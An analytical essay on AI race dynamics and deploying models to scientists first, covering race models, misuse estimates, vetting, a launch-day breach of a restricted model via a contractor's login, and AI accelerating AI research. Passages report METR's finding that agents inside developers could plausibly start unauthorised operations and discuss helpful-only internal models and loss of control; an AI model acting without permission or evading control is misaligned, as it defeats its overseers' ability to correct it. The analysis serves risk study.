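The team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI succeeds with probability *s*, the winning team's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' safety levels don't affect these probabilities.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners, because dropping all precautions adds only one point to a team's score.

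Armstrong and colleagues then find the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know. In the table, *x* is the winner's capability and *Δ* is the gap between the two most capable teams. Safety cannot exceed 1.

| Teams know | Winner's safety level | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *μ* / (*en*) | 1 − *μ* / (*en*), or 0 if *μ* ≥ *en* |
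| Only their own | *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1) | If *μ* < *en* − *e* + 1: 1 − *nμ* / [(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)]. Otherwise: (*en* − *e* + 1)<sup>*n*</sup> / [(*n* + 1)*μ*<sup>*n*</sup>] |
| Everyone's | *Δ* / *e* | If *μ* < *e*: 1 − *μ* / [*e*(*n* + 1)]. Otherwise add (*μ* − *e*)<sup>*n*+1</sup> / [*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*<sup>*n*</sup>] |

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2, with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2. If neither team knows either capability, both choose total safety, and A wins without risk. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that number. A then chooses a safety level of 0.75 and wins with 0.75 points to B's 0.6, with a 25% chance of disaster.

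If both capabilities are public, A knows that B could score 1.2 by dropping all precautions. A can stay ahead only by lowering its own safety level to 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster 70%. But if B's capability were only 0.4, A could take every precaution and still win.

| Teams know | A = 1.5, B = 1.2 | A = 1.5, B = 0.4 | Average over all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
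| Only their own | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 70% | 0% | 42% |

Public knowledge raises the average danger here because close races are common. With these settings, in three quarters of races between two randomly chosen teams, the gap is small enough to make the leader cut corners. The result can reverse when teams are less hostile and skill matters less. If *e* and *μ* are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know everyone's.

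Adding teams can do more harm than revealing capabilities. With five teams instead of two, and *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2 as before, the average chances of disaster are 60%, 67% and 67%. ChatGPT probably both added teams and revealed capabilities, since it encouraged investors to fund new developers and gave competitors a product to measure themselves against.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that competitive position affects safety. People played a short, stylised race, and those who fell behind tended to make less safe choices. The researchers found this in an exploratory analysis, not a preregistered test, and the players risked only their own payoffs. The finding is consistent with Google's behaviour in December 2022, but ordinary fear of losing customers could also explain that behaviour.

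### When does it help to know a rival's capabilities?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If two competitors have scores *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub>, the first wins with probability

**exp(*mk*<sub>1</sub>) / [exp(*mk*<sub>1</sub>) + exp(*mk*<sub>2</sub>)]**

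The number *m* measures how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a competitor wins about 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and nearly always if *m* is 60. Competitors have less reason to cut corners when the race is less decisive.

When knowledge is public, competitors who learn that they are far apart can relax, but those who learn that they are close cut back on safety. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when *m* is above that.

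They illustrate the two effects with cases from the Cold War. When the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, the United States saw that it had a close rival and sped up its own programme. Secrecy about long-range missiles was dangerous because the United States wrongly believed it was far behind and had built 40 by 1961, when the Soviet Union had four.

ChatGPT resembles Sputnik in that Google was close behind and reacted quickly. But an early lead in the consumer market has not been very decisive. Google recovered well enough to alarm OpenAI three years later, and Anthropic grew rapidly after giving up its early lead. In a market like that, public knowledge of rivals' models should reduce the danger, according to this account. Developers who believe that the first company to build superintelligence will win everything may still behave as if every small lead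 mattered.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which two firms choose over time how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the leading firm's capability passes what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Both race if this risk is low, but if it is high, the leader stops at times to let safety research or its rival catch up. At intermediate levels, either pattern can sustain itself, depending largely on what each firm expects of the other.

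Their model also shows why a lucrative market makes restraint harder. Suppose the risk is the same however far capability exceeds safety. Two equally capable firms at the limit of what is safe then do better by pacing than by racing only if

**annual risk of disaster ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)**

Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of top development speed, *α* is how quickly a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and *β* is how quickly they shrink as its rival's capability grows. If *g* is 0.5 and *α* − *β* is 0.04, a firm does better by pacing once the annual risk reaches about 2%. If a large new market doubles *α* − *β*, that threshold rises to about 4%, so firms will race at risks between 2% and 4% that would otherwise have made them slow down.

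Restraint is even harder when progress is hidden. In one version of the model, a firm's internal capabilities become visible only when it deploys them. The longer deployment takes, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts, and the more tempting it is to break an informal agreement to go slowly. Deploying in science first would create this problem if only a few employees could use the new models. The problem would be much smaller if thousands of outside scientists had access, because rivals would soon hear what the models could do.

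### Was the race coming anyway?

Developers were competing long before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. OpenAI began in 2015 partly as a counterweight to Google, and it had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020. States were interested too. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Vladimir Putin saying in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". Delaying the launch of chatbots would not have ended the competition between developers or between states.

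Deploying AI in science first might also have made some of the competition between developers more secretive. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to help build the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to make one. AI developers that heard only rumours of one another's work might have overestimated their rivals in the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would itself encourage secrecy, making public debate and cooperation on safety more difficult. Consumer products partly counteract this secrecy because anyone can test them, though a developer may have a much stronger model that it hasn't released.

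Consumer products probably brought regulation forward as well. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but legislators greatly strengthened its rules for general models after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in England. Fudenberg and Koh describe how, by September 2026, Amodei was calling for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. This partly fulfills Sutskever's prediction that fierce competitors would cooperate, although endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying it out.

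The total computing power behind AI models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, or roughly 36-fold over three years. Nobody can say how much of that growth would have happened without consumer products, because there is no comparison case in which the laboratories kept their chatbots private.

We can reasonably say that ChatGPT's launch led Google to rush out products in the winter of 2022–23, move staff from other work to do so, and drew much of the money that went into generative AI in 2023. Its effect on the size of the race today is less clear, because business customers now fund much of the race and governments have their own reasons to compete.

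The answer also depends on whether we are judging one launch or the whole practice of selling to consumers. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, Google or Anthropic might well have launched a chatbot within a year or so. OpenAI's decision alone may therefore have sped up the race by only months. If every developer had kept its general models from the public, Google's search business would have faced no immediate threat, and the rush that began that December would probably have been much smaller.

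## Does giving scientists access first reduce misuse?

Giving scientists access first probably reduces common misuse, such as fraud and propaganda, because far fewer people can use the model. The effect on rare but very serious misuse is less certain. A developer can block the most dangerous abilities of a consumer model, but virologists and security researchers need some of those abilities for their work, so the model released to scientists is more dangerous.

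### Many users or dangerous abilities

A rough way to estimate the harm is

**expected harm = users × share who are malicious × harm each can do**

Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 million consumers use a model whose dangerous abilities the developer has blocked. Each year, one in 10,000 of them misuses it and does $10,000 of damage, mostly through fraud. The damage totals $500 million a year.

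Suppose instead that the developer gives the unblocked model to 100,000 vetted scientists, and that one in a million misuses it each year. That is an average of one person every ten years. If that person does $1 billion of damage, the average damage is $100 million a year, and science first is safer. If that person does $10 billion of damage, the average is $1 billion a year, and consumer first is safer. The two orders are equally harmful if that person does $5 billion of damage.

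| Who has access | Users | Misusers a year | Harm each | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers, dangerous abilities blocked | 500 million | 50,000 | $10,000 | $500 million |
| Vetted scientists, nothing blocked | 100,000 | 0.1 | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Vetted scientists, nothing blocked, worse disaster | 100,000 | 0.1 | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Outsiders with a stolen login, nothing blocked | 20 | 1 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
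| Consumers, nothing blocked | 500 million | 50 able to cause a disaster | $1 billion | $50 billion |

The last two rows matter most for policy. Twenty outsiders who share a stolen login, one of whom is malicious, add ten times as much expected harm as all 100,000 scientists, so the benefit of vetting depends on keeping logins secure. Giving everyone the unblocked model would be far worse than either order of release, even if only one malicious consumer in a thousand had the skill to cause a disaster. The formula gives a strong reason to keep dangerous abilities from the public, but a much weaker one to withhold the rest of the model, since that would prevent only the $500 million of ordinary misuse and would deny the public all the model's benefits.

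The averages also don't show when the harm would happen. Fraud happens every day, so people can measure it and respond. The scientists in this example do no harm in nine years out of ten, and their record would give no warning of the disaster.

### Propaganda made with a consumer product

Malicious users also add to the risk only to the extent that AI lets them do more harm than they could have done anyway, and this added harm is often hard to judge. Examples include two influence campaigns that used ChatGPT, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. One was a Russian campaign aimed at Latin America, and the other was an Iranian campaign about the conflict between the United States and Iran.

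OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and it had rated few above 2. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that OpenAI gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, the first it had considered high-impact. The Russian operators mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation. They also spread a fake recording in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the Bolivian government had to deny it.

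The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The articles drew few comments, and the operators' AI-written social media posts also drew little attention.

ChatGPT was only part of the reason for the Russian campaign's reach. The operators ran a front called the Social Research Center. Its Latin American staff wrote most of its material themselves and seem not to have known who employed them. OpenAI thought both campaigns closely resembled older ones and used AI "to make some of the workflows easier".

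If ChatGPT had been restricted to scientists, these operators would have lost a useful assistant, though they might have turned to an open model. OpenAI would also have known less about them. Huo reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that the Russians used ChatGPT to update their bosses. Those updates discussed pay and hiring at the centre, so OpenAI concluded that the Russians probably controlled it. Consumer products attract propagandists but also let the developer monitor them. Monitoring was slow in the Iranian case, where the first known article appeared in July 2025 and the last in October 2026.

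### How developers screen scientists

Trusted access is supposed to keep out people who would misuse a model. OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form for the preview of its biology model GPT-Rosalind, asks about an organisation's purpose, governance and security. The organisation must do research with a clear public benefit and have a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person accountable for safety. It must also protect accounts from intruders and promptly withdraw access from anyone who no longer needs it. Whoever submits the form then shows government identification and gives basic information about the business.

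The applicant does much of this screening. OpenAI assesses the organisation, and the organisation decides which of its staff can be trusted. That is sensible for a large drug company, which employs people to do this. But the Social Research Center had real employees doing real research, and a state that set up a similar front in biology could truthfully fill in much of the form.

Monitoring is meant to catch whatever screening misses. Anthropic keeps prompts and replies for 30 days, which lets it investigate a suspicious user after the event. However, some security customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would store nothing can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2 until Anthropic finishes a system that can monitor prompts stored on customers' own computers. Until then, Anthropic has the fewest records to examine for some of the people with the strongest hacking tools.

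No application form can reliably identify a trusted person with bad intentions. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, posted the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, though he died before any trial. Ivins had the qualifications, institutional affiliation and legitimate purpose required by a trusted access scheme.

An honest scientist can also help attackers by publishing. Vetting controls who uses the model, but anyone can study a published paper or software patch. It may contain the part of the model's work that an attacker could not have produced alone.

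### The breach on launch day

A handful of people in a private group on the chat service Discord gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced that the model was too good at hacking for general release. Bloomberg broke the story two weeks later. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group used the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that they guessed where the model was on the network, using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

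The group had used the model regularly since then, though reportedly not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no sign of activity beyond the contractor's systems. Neither the vetting of Glasswing partners nor two weeks of monitoring had kept the group out, and a criminal group could have done a lot of harm in that time.

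David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". About 40 companies had the model, so thousands of people probably did. He also thought China must have got in if a chat group could, but he offered no evidence.

The breach was less serious than the theft of a model's weights, because Anthropic could still shut the intruders out. Nobody could do that after the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023. But weights could be stolen from AI companies too. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay about how these companies protect their models, judges that their security could probably stop criminal gangs and insiders but not a capable state. The contractor's login suggests that Anthropic's security was weaker than the essay judged.

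### What AI adds to the biological risk

Anthropic says that Mythos-level models are advanced enough in biology that people could misuse them to make weapons, and OpenAI cites biological misuse as the reason for vetting GPT-Rosalind's users. Biosecurity researchers were worried about such misuse before either model existed.

Some of their evidence comes from tests of knowledge, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and its partners published in April 2025. Its questions cover practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. A month later, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make such weapons.

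Models have become much better at biology since then. OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind on unpublished RNA sequences with Dyno Therapeutics, which designs gene therapies. The model beat 95% of 57 earlier scores by human experts at predicting what a sequence does, and about 84% at designing new sequences. Those results count only the best of ten attempts, so they overstate the model's typical performance. In protein design, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, up from 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. These tests measure skills that drug developers want, but making a weapon would take much more.

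The best evidence on the other side is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. The core tasks were finished by 5.2% of those who could use AI models and 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. Today's models are far stronger, so the trial can't show that they are safe, but it suggests that scores on written tests exaggerate what a beginner can do in a laboratory.

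Which order is safer depends partly on whether a lack of practical skill is what stops most people. If it is, it would still stop most of the malicious people among 500 million consumers. A malicious scientist already has the skill, a laboratory and a plausible reason to order supplies, so AI might help that one person more than it helps a thousand beginners. A careful developer would therefore worry at least as much about the few people for whom it removes the blocks as about whether the blocks hold in the consumer product.

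A short delay before general release would do little to prevent biological misuse. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warned after the April breach that AI's biological skills could plausibly jump within six to twelve months, as Mythos Preview's hacking skills had. Vaccines take years to roll out, so a nine-week wait like the one for Fable 5 would not give defenders enough time to prepare.

### A head start in cybersecurity

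Nine weeks is worth much more to people who defend software. Once a company fixes a flaw, attackers can't use it on any computer that has installed the update, however good their AI becomes. Mozilla, for example, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. If attackers had received the model on the same day, they could have searched for the same flaws while Mozilla was still fixing them.

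That is a serious danger because flaws can now be exploited so quickly. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the average time from the discovery of a flaw to a confirmed way of exploiting it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026. Willison quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the free operating system Linux, as saying that AI-written reports of flaws had been mostly worthless until about a month earlier, when they suddenly became good. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the free data-transfer tool curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. A head start therefore helps only if the defenders have enough people to use it.

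Cryptography shows how little separates research from attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found a better way to attack HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes prove that a message or a website is genuine. HAWK was meant to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard, and had survived two years of expert review.

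The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of paid use to halve HAWK's effective key length. For one small version, the expected work to recover a secret key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack did no damage. Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June and published it, with code to demonstrate it, on 28 July. PostQuantum.com reported that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

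Science-first deployment ought to produce results like this one, where the attack on HAWK was found before anyone depended on the scheme. But the Anthropic researcher who ran the project was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave the model general encouragement and project management. A dishonest user with the same access and budget might have found the attack and kept it secret until HAWK was in use. The prompts would probably have looked much the same, so a classifier could hardly have told the two users apart.

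Anthropic ended its account by asking what researchers should do if a model breaks a system people already rely on. Something similar was already happening with PHP.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a programming language, runs more than 70% of websites by some estimates. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer had seen the first signs of one flaw in 2024, when nobody knew how to exploit it. Every possible fix risked breaking something else, and the small security team could not agree on one.

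A scan with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026 does not seem to have resolved the problem. On 11 August the security firm Calif reported a way to exploit the flaw, which it had found in an audit that OpenAI funded. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day, and Google's security company Wiz reported it on 24 August. The fix then became the PHP Foundation's top priority, and several people eventually worked on it around the clock. It was released 71 days after Calif's report.

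*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the secret began to leak about two days before the PHP Foundation released the fix, when rumours appeared on social media. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the original. Chainguard, a company that had received the fix in advance so that it could update its customers on time, released it early, allowing attackers to study it. The PHP Foundation brought its own release forward by a day. By then, companies and governments were taking hundreds of websites offline.

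Some attackers may have known about PHP2Shell before the fixes were released. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fixes, and reports mass activity soon after their release. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a group with suspected links to China that used AI in its attack. In November, PHP had to fix seven more critical flaws, one of them caused by an incomplete October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

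Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The alarm seems reasonable, because attackers compromised 25 servers and a government-affiliated network even though defenders had known about the flaw first. Still, the known damage is small for a flaw in so much of the web.

It is less clear whether restricted access to AI gave the defenders their lead. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) credits Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to the company's restricted cybersecurity models. But Calif says it used only publicly available models. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of these was GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Calif thought knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model.

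If Calif is right, attackers could have been using the same model since July. The defenders were ahead because OpenAI had paid experts to look. Restricting access to GPT-5.6 Sol would have made their lead more secure, but only if Calif had been an approved user.

A head start also helps only people who install the fix. Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems may never get it. Those systems became less safe on 21 October, because any attacker could then use the fix to find the flaw.

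### Who gets left out

Trusted access lets a few companies decide who may do certain kinds of research. An honest biologist at a small university abroad was not eligible for GPT-Rosalind at first, and might still be refused today because the university has no compliance office. HAWK's designers are leading academics, but they learned of its weakness from a company whose model was not on general release. In a field where AI finds the flaws, whoever has the best model can examine everyone else's work, and few others can examine theirs.

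The choice of first users can also look arbitrary. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) points out that the intruders had access to Mythos Preview before the US government's cybersecurity agency did. Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" that month, although OpenAI was also limiting its cybersecurity models to vetted users.

The developers reply that they restrict only the dangerous part and are widening access to it. Anthropic can point to Fable, and OpenAI has promised defenders who lack resources $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity programme. OpenAI also says more than 30 open-source projects, including Python and curl, have agreed to join Patch the Planet.

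This is a good answer for most scientists but a poor one for those who study viruses or software security. Willison, who was not a Glasswing partner, called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". He could expect to benefit from their patches without having the model. A biologist waiting for access gets no such benefit from a rival laboratory that already has it, and may lose the discovery to that laboratory. OpenAI alone decides which research has a clear public benefit, and rejected applicants learn from the form only that they may be eligible in future.

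## Does it matter which science comes first?

The order matters a great deal because some fields would mostly help protect people, others would create dangers as well as protections, and AI research would produce stronger AI. Developers have the most to gain from AI research, and their own employees do it.

A tool that predicts protein structures speeds up one step in biology. A biologist still has to choose a protein, work out what its shape means and run the experiments. A general model that plans experiments and interprets the results shortens many of these steps, so it speeds up the biologist's work, whether that is making a vaccine or making a virus more dangerous. A model that improves AI helps produce a better model, which can then help with the next improvement and with biology, hacking and everything else general models do.

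That loop could bring dangerous abilities sooner in many fields at once. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in a November 2026 *Technical primer* that progress could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. AISI adds that, for now, people set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

### When the scientists work for the developer

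The most serious objection to putting science first is that a developer's AI researchers are scientists too, although supporters of the policy usually have chemists and doctors in mind. A company could keep its strongest model from the public, have its own staff use it to build a stronger one, and truthfully say that science came first.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why a developer might use an advanced model for its own AI research before selling it. First, AI researchers are its scarcest and most valuable staff, and a company that could add the equivalent of tens of millions of researchers might progress so fast that its income from selling models would look small by comparison. Second, selling the model would give rivals the same help. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, expected the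 second reason to grow stronger as models got better at research.

Making the public wait would also free the computing power that developers use to serve customers. But developers would lose the revenue from those customers, which helps explain why they still sell most of their best models.

Even so, their own staff get a head start. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and that an Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes a more recent case, in which Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The public got a model of this class, Fable 5, nine weeks after the announcement,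 so Anthropic's employees had at least a 15-week lead.

Some of that time goes to safety testing, which a developer should do no matter who gets the model next. Delaney and Acharya also see the gap as a possible "adaptation buffer", when defenders could use the new model before attackers. Anthropic later did roughly this with Project Glasswing. But a developer's staff can spend the same weeks building the next model.

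The internal version may also have weaker safeguards than the one customers get. Stix and colleagues give the example of "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and which researchers use in experiments. A model that helps train its successor needs computing power and may need the company's code and training data, and this access makes any misalignment more dangerous. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small operations without permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. Any company could have left METR's review without the public knowing, including one with worse results.

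*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), classes AI research as a high-stakes use, alongside military work and critical infrastructure. Researchers still know little about which abilities or tendencies would make an AI system escape human control, so the playbook concentrates on things people can already limit: where the system works, what it can reach and what it may do without permission. It also recommends checking whether one failure could cause others. In AI research, Delaney and Acharya warn, a flawed model used to train its successors could pass its flaws on to them. The models the developer uses to check its work might then have the same flaws.

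### How much AI research can AI do?

AI already writes most of the code at some AI developers. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed Claude Code. Anthropic says its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

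Research involves much more than writing code. Epoch AI, a research group, has listed over sixty tasks that go into AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI systems automate it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet published. One question was how to describe and control the "personas" that a language model adopts. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented graphics chips and internet access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results on a conference scale from 1 to 6.

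The authors gave the agents' papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done nearly all the engineering, including repairing crashed computers and running hundreds of experiments, although nine of the 11 colleagues Kirgis surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But they lacked judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats but kept the same research design. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

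Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failings. But two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Agents have also beaten people at AI research tasks with an automatic score, such as training a small language model as quickly as possible. Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of a leading developer's progress comes from that kind of work and how much requires open-ended research.

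### Twice as fast at Anthropic

A developer can speed up its research without handing whole projects to AI systems. People can choose the ideas while the systems carry out the experiments. From August to October 2026, METR used internal records and staff interviews to study how much this was helping Anthropic.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Their main analysis of combined benchmark scores gave 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. They ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October.

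Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what such a speed-up would require of researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Capability grows through more computing power and through better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply the whole increase, so

**speed-up in methods = 2 + (past share of progress from computing power ÷ past share from methods)**

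If each used to supply half of the progress, methods must now improve three times as fast. Discovering methods also takes computing power for experiments. If researchers' work and computing power matter equally, tripling the pace with the same computing power takes nine (3<sup>2</sup>) times as much work. Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times, and perhaps ten today because the easiest ideas are found first.

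Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very loose evidence because staff voted with emoji. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on how much computing power experiments need. If researchers' work counted for three quarters and computing power for one quarter, tripling the pace would take only about 4.3 times as much work.

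Outsiders can check very little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Mythos and miss the lasting change of pace, which appears only when unreleased models are included.

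Anthropic's reports have been somewhat more reassuring than METR's reviews of them. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

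Faster progress also makes a head start of the same length a bigger advantage. At twice the old pace, a 15-week lead covers as much progress as 30 weeks used to. If progress kept speeding up, a policy that made the public wait a fixed number of months would leave the public further behind each year.

All of this happened at a company that sells to businesses and the public, so AI research can be automated without a science-first policy. The policy would increase the risk if the developer's own researchers counted as scientists, because fewer outsiders would have a recent model to check the developer's claims against. Giving new models to university scientists at the same time as the developer's staff would partly solve that problem, but would leave less time for safety testing.

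### Speeding up protection

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt of Forethought, a research organisation, see an opportunity in the same speed-up. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), they argue for choosing the uses of AI that reduce the greatest risks and bringing those forward. They have three groups in mind:

- tools that help people understand what is coming, such as AI forecasters
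- tools that help rivals to cooperate, such as automated negotiators or systems that check whether states are keeping a treaty
- work against particular dangers, such as monitoring for new pathogens, better information security and automated alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

Extra effort might speed up tools that companies already want to build by only weeks or months, but it might bring neglected ones many months or even years earlier. It probably won't advance any useful tool by decades. When AI is improving quickly, though, a few months could be enough for protection to arrive before the danger it is meant to stop.

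People can start speeding up beneficial uses of AI without permission or a treaty. They can collect examples of good work for training, write tests that measure the relevant abilities, persuade developers to set aside computing power, and make tools easier for institutions to adopt. Slowing down a dangerous use is harder, because anyone who ignores an agreement to slow down can still build it.

This proposal depends much less on deployment order than Hassabis's does. A company could sell its new model to everyone on the first day and still give alignment researchers a large share of its computing power. It could also give scientists the model a year early and spend nothing on alignment.

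### Can protective research stay separate?

A simple example with invented figures shows how much depends on keeping the two kinds of research apart. Suppose that without AI's help, a dangerous capability will arrive in 24 months and protection against it in 30. AI can speed up the research that takes 18 of those 30 months, but not the 12 months of trials, manufacturing and training people.

| What AI speeds up | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Result |
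|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 24 | Month 30 | Six months without protection |
| Both kinds of research, twofold | Month 12 | Month 21 | Nine months without protection |
| Protective research only, twofold | Month 24 | Month 21 | Protection is three months early |
| Protective research twofold, dangerous research by 20% | Month 20 | Month 21 | One month without protection |

Speeding up dangerous and protective research equally makes matters worse here, because protection includes steps that AI can't shorten. Speeding up only the protective research works, but it leaves little room for error. If the same effort also makes the dangerous research more than about 14% faster, the danger again arrives before the protection.

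Forethought recognises this risk. Its *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) say that negotiation tools are probably far enough from core AI research to have little effect on its pace. However, automating research in one field could help automate it in another, and Forethought would weigh that downside against the benefit. Whether the proposal works for alignment research depends on how large the downside is.

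The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that the overlap is large. The question about personas came from researchers at AISI and bears on how well people can control a model, while the question about tables was ordinary machine learning with some value for reliability. The agents did the engineering for both projects but failed at both for much the same reasons. Two projects are too few to be sure, but an agent with better research judgement would probably have done better on both.

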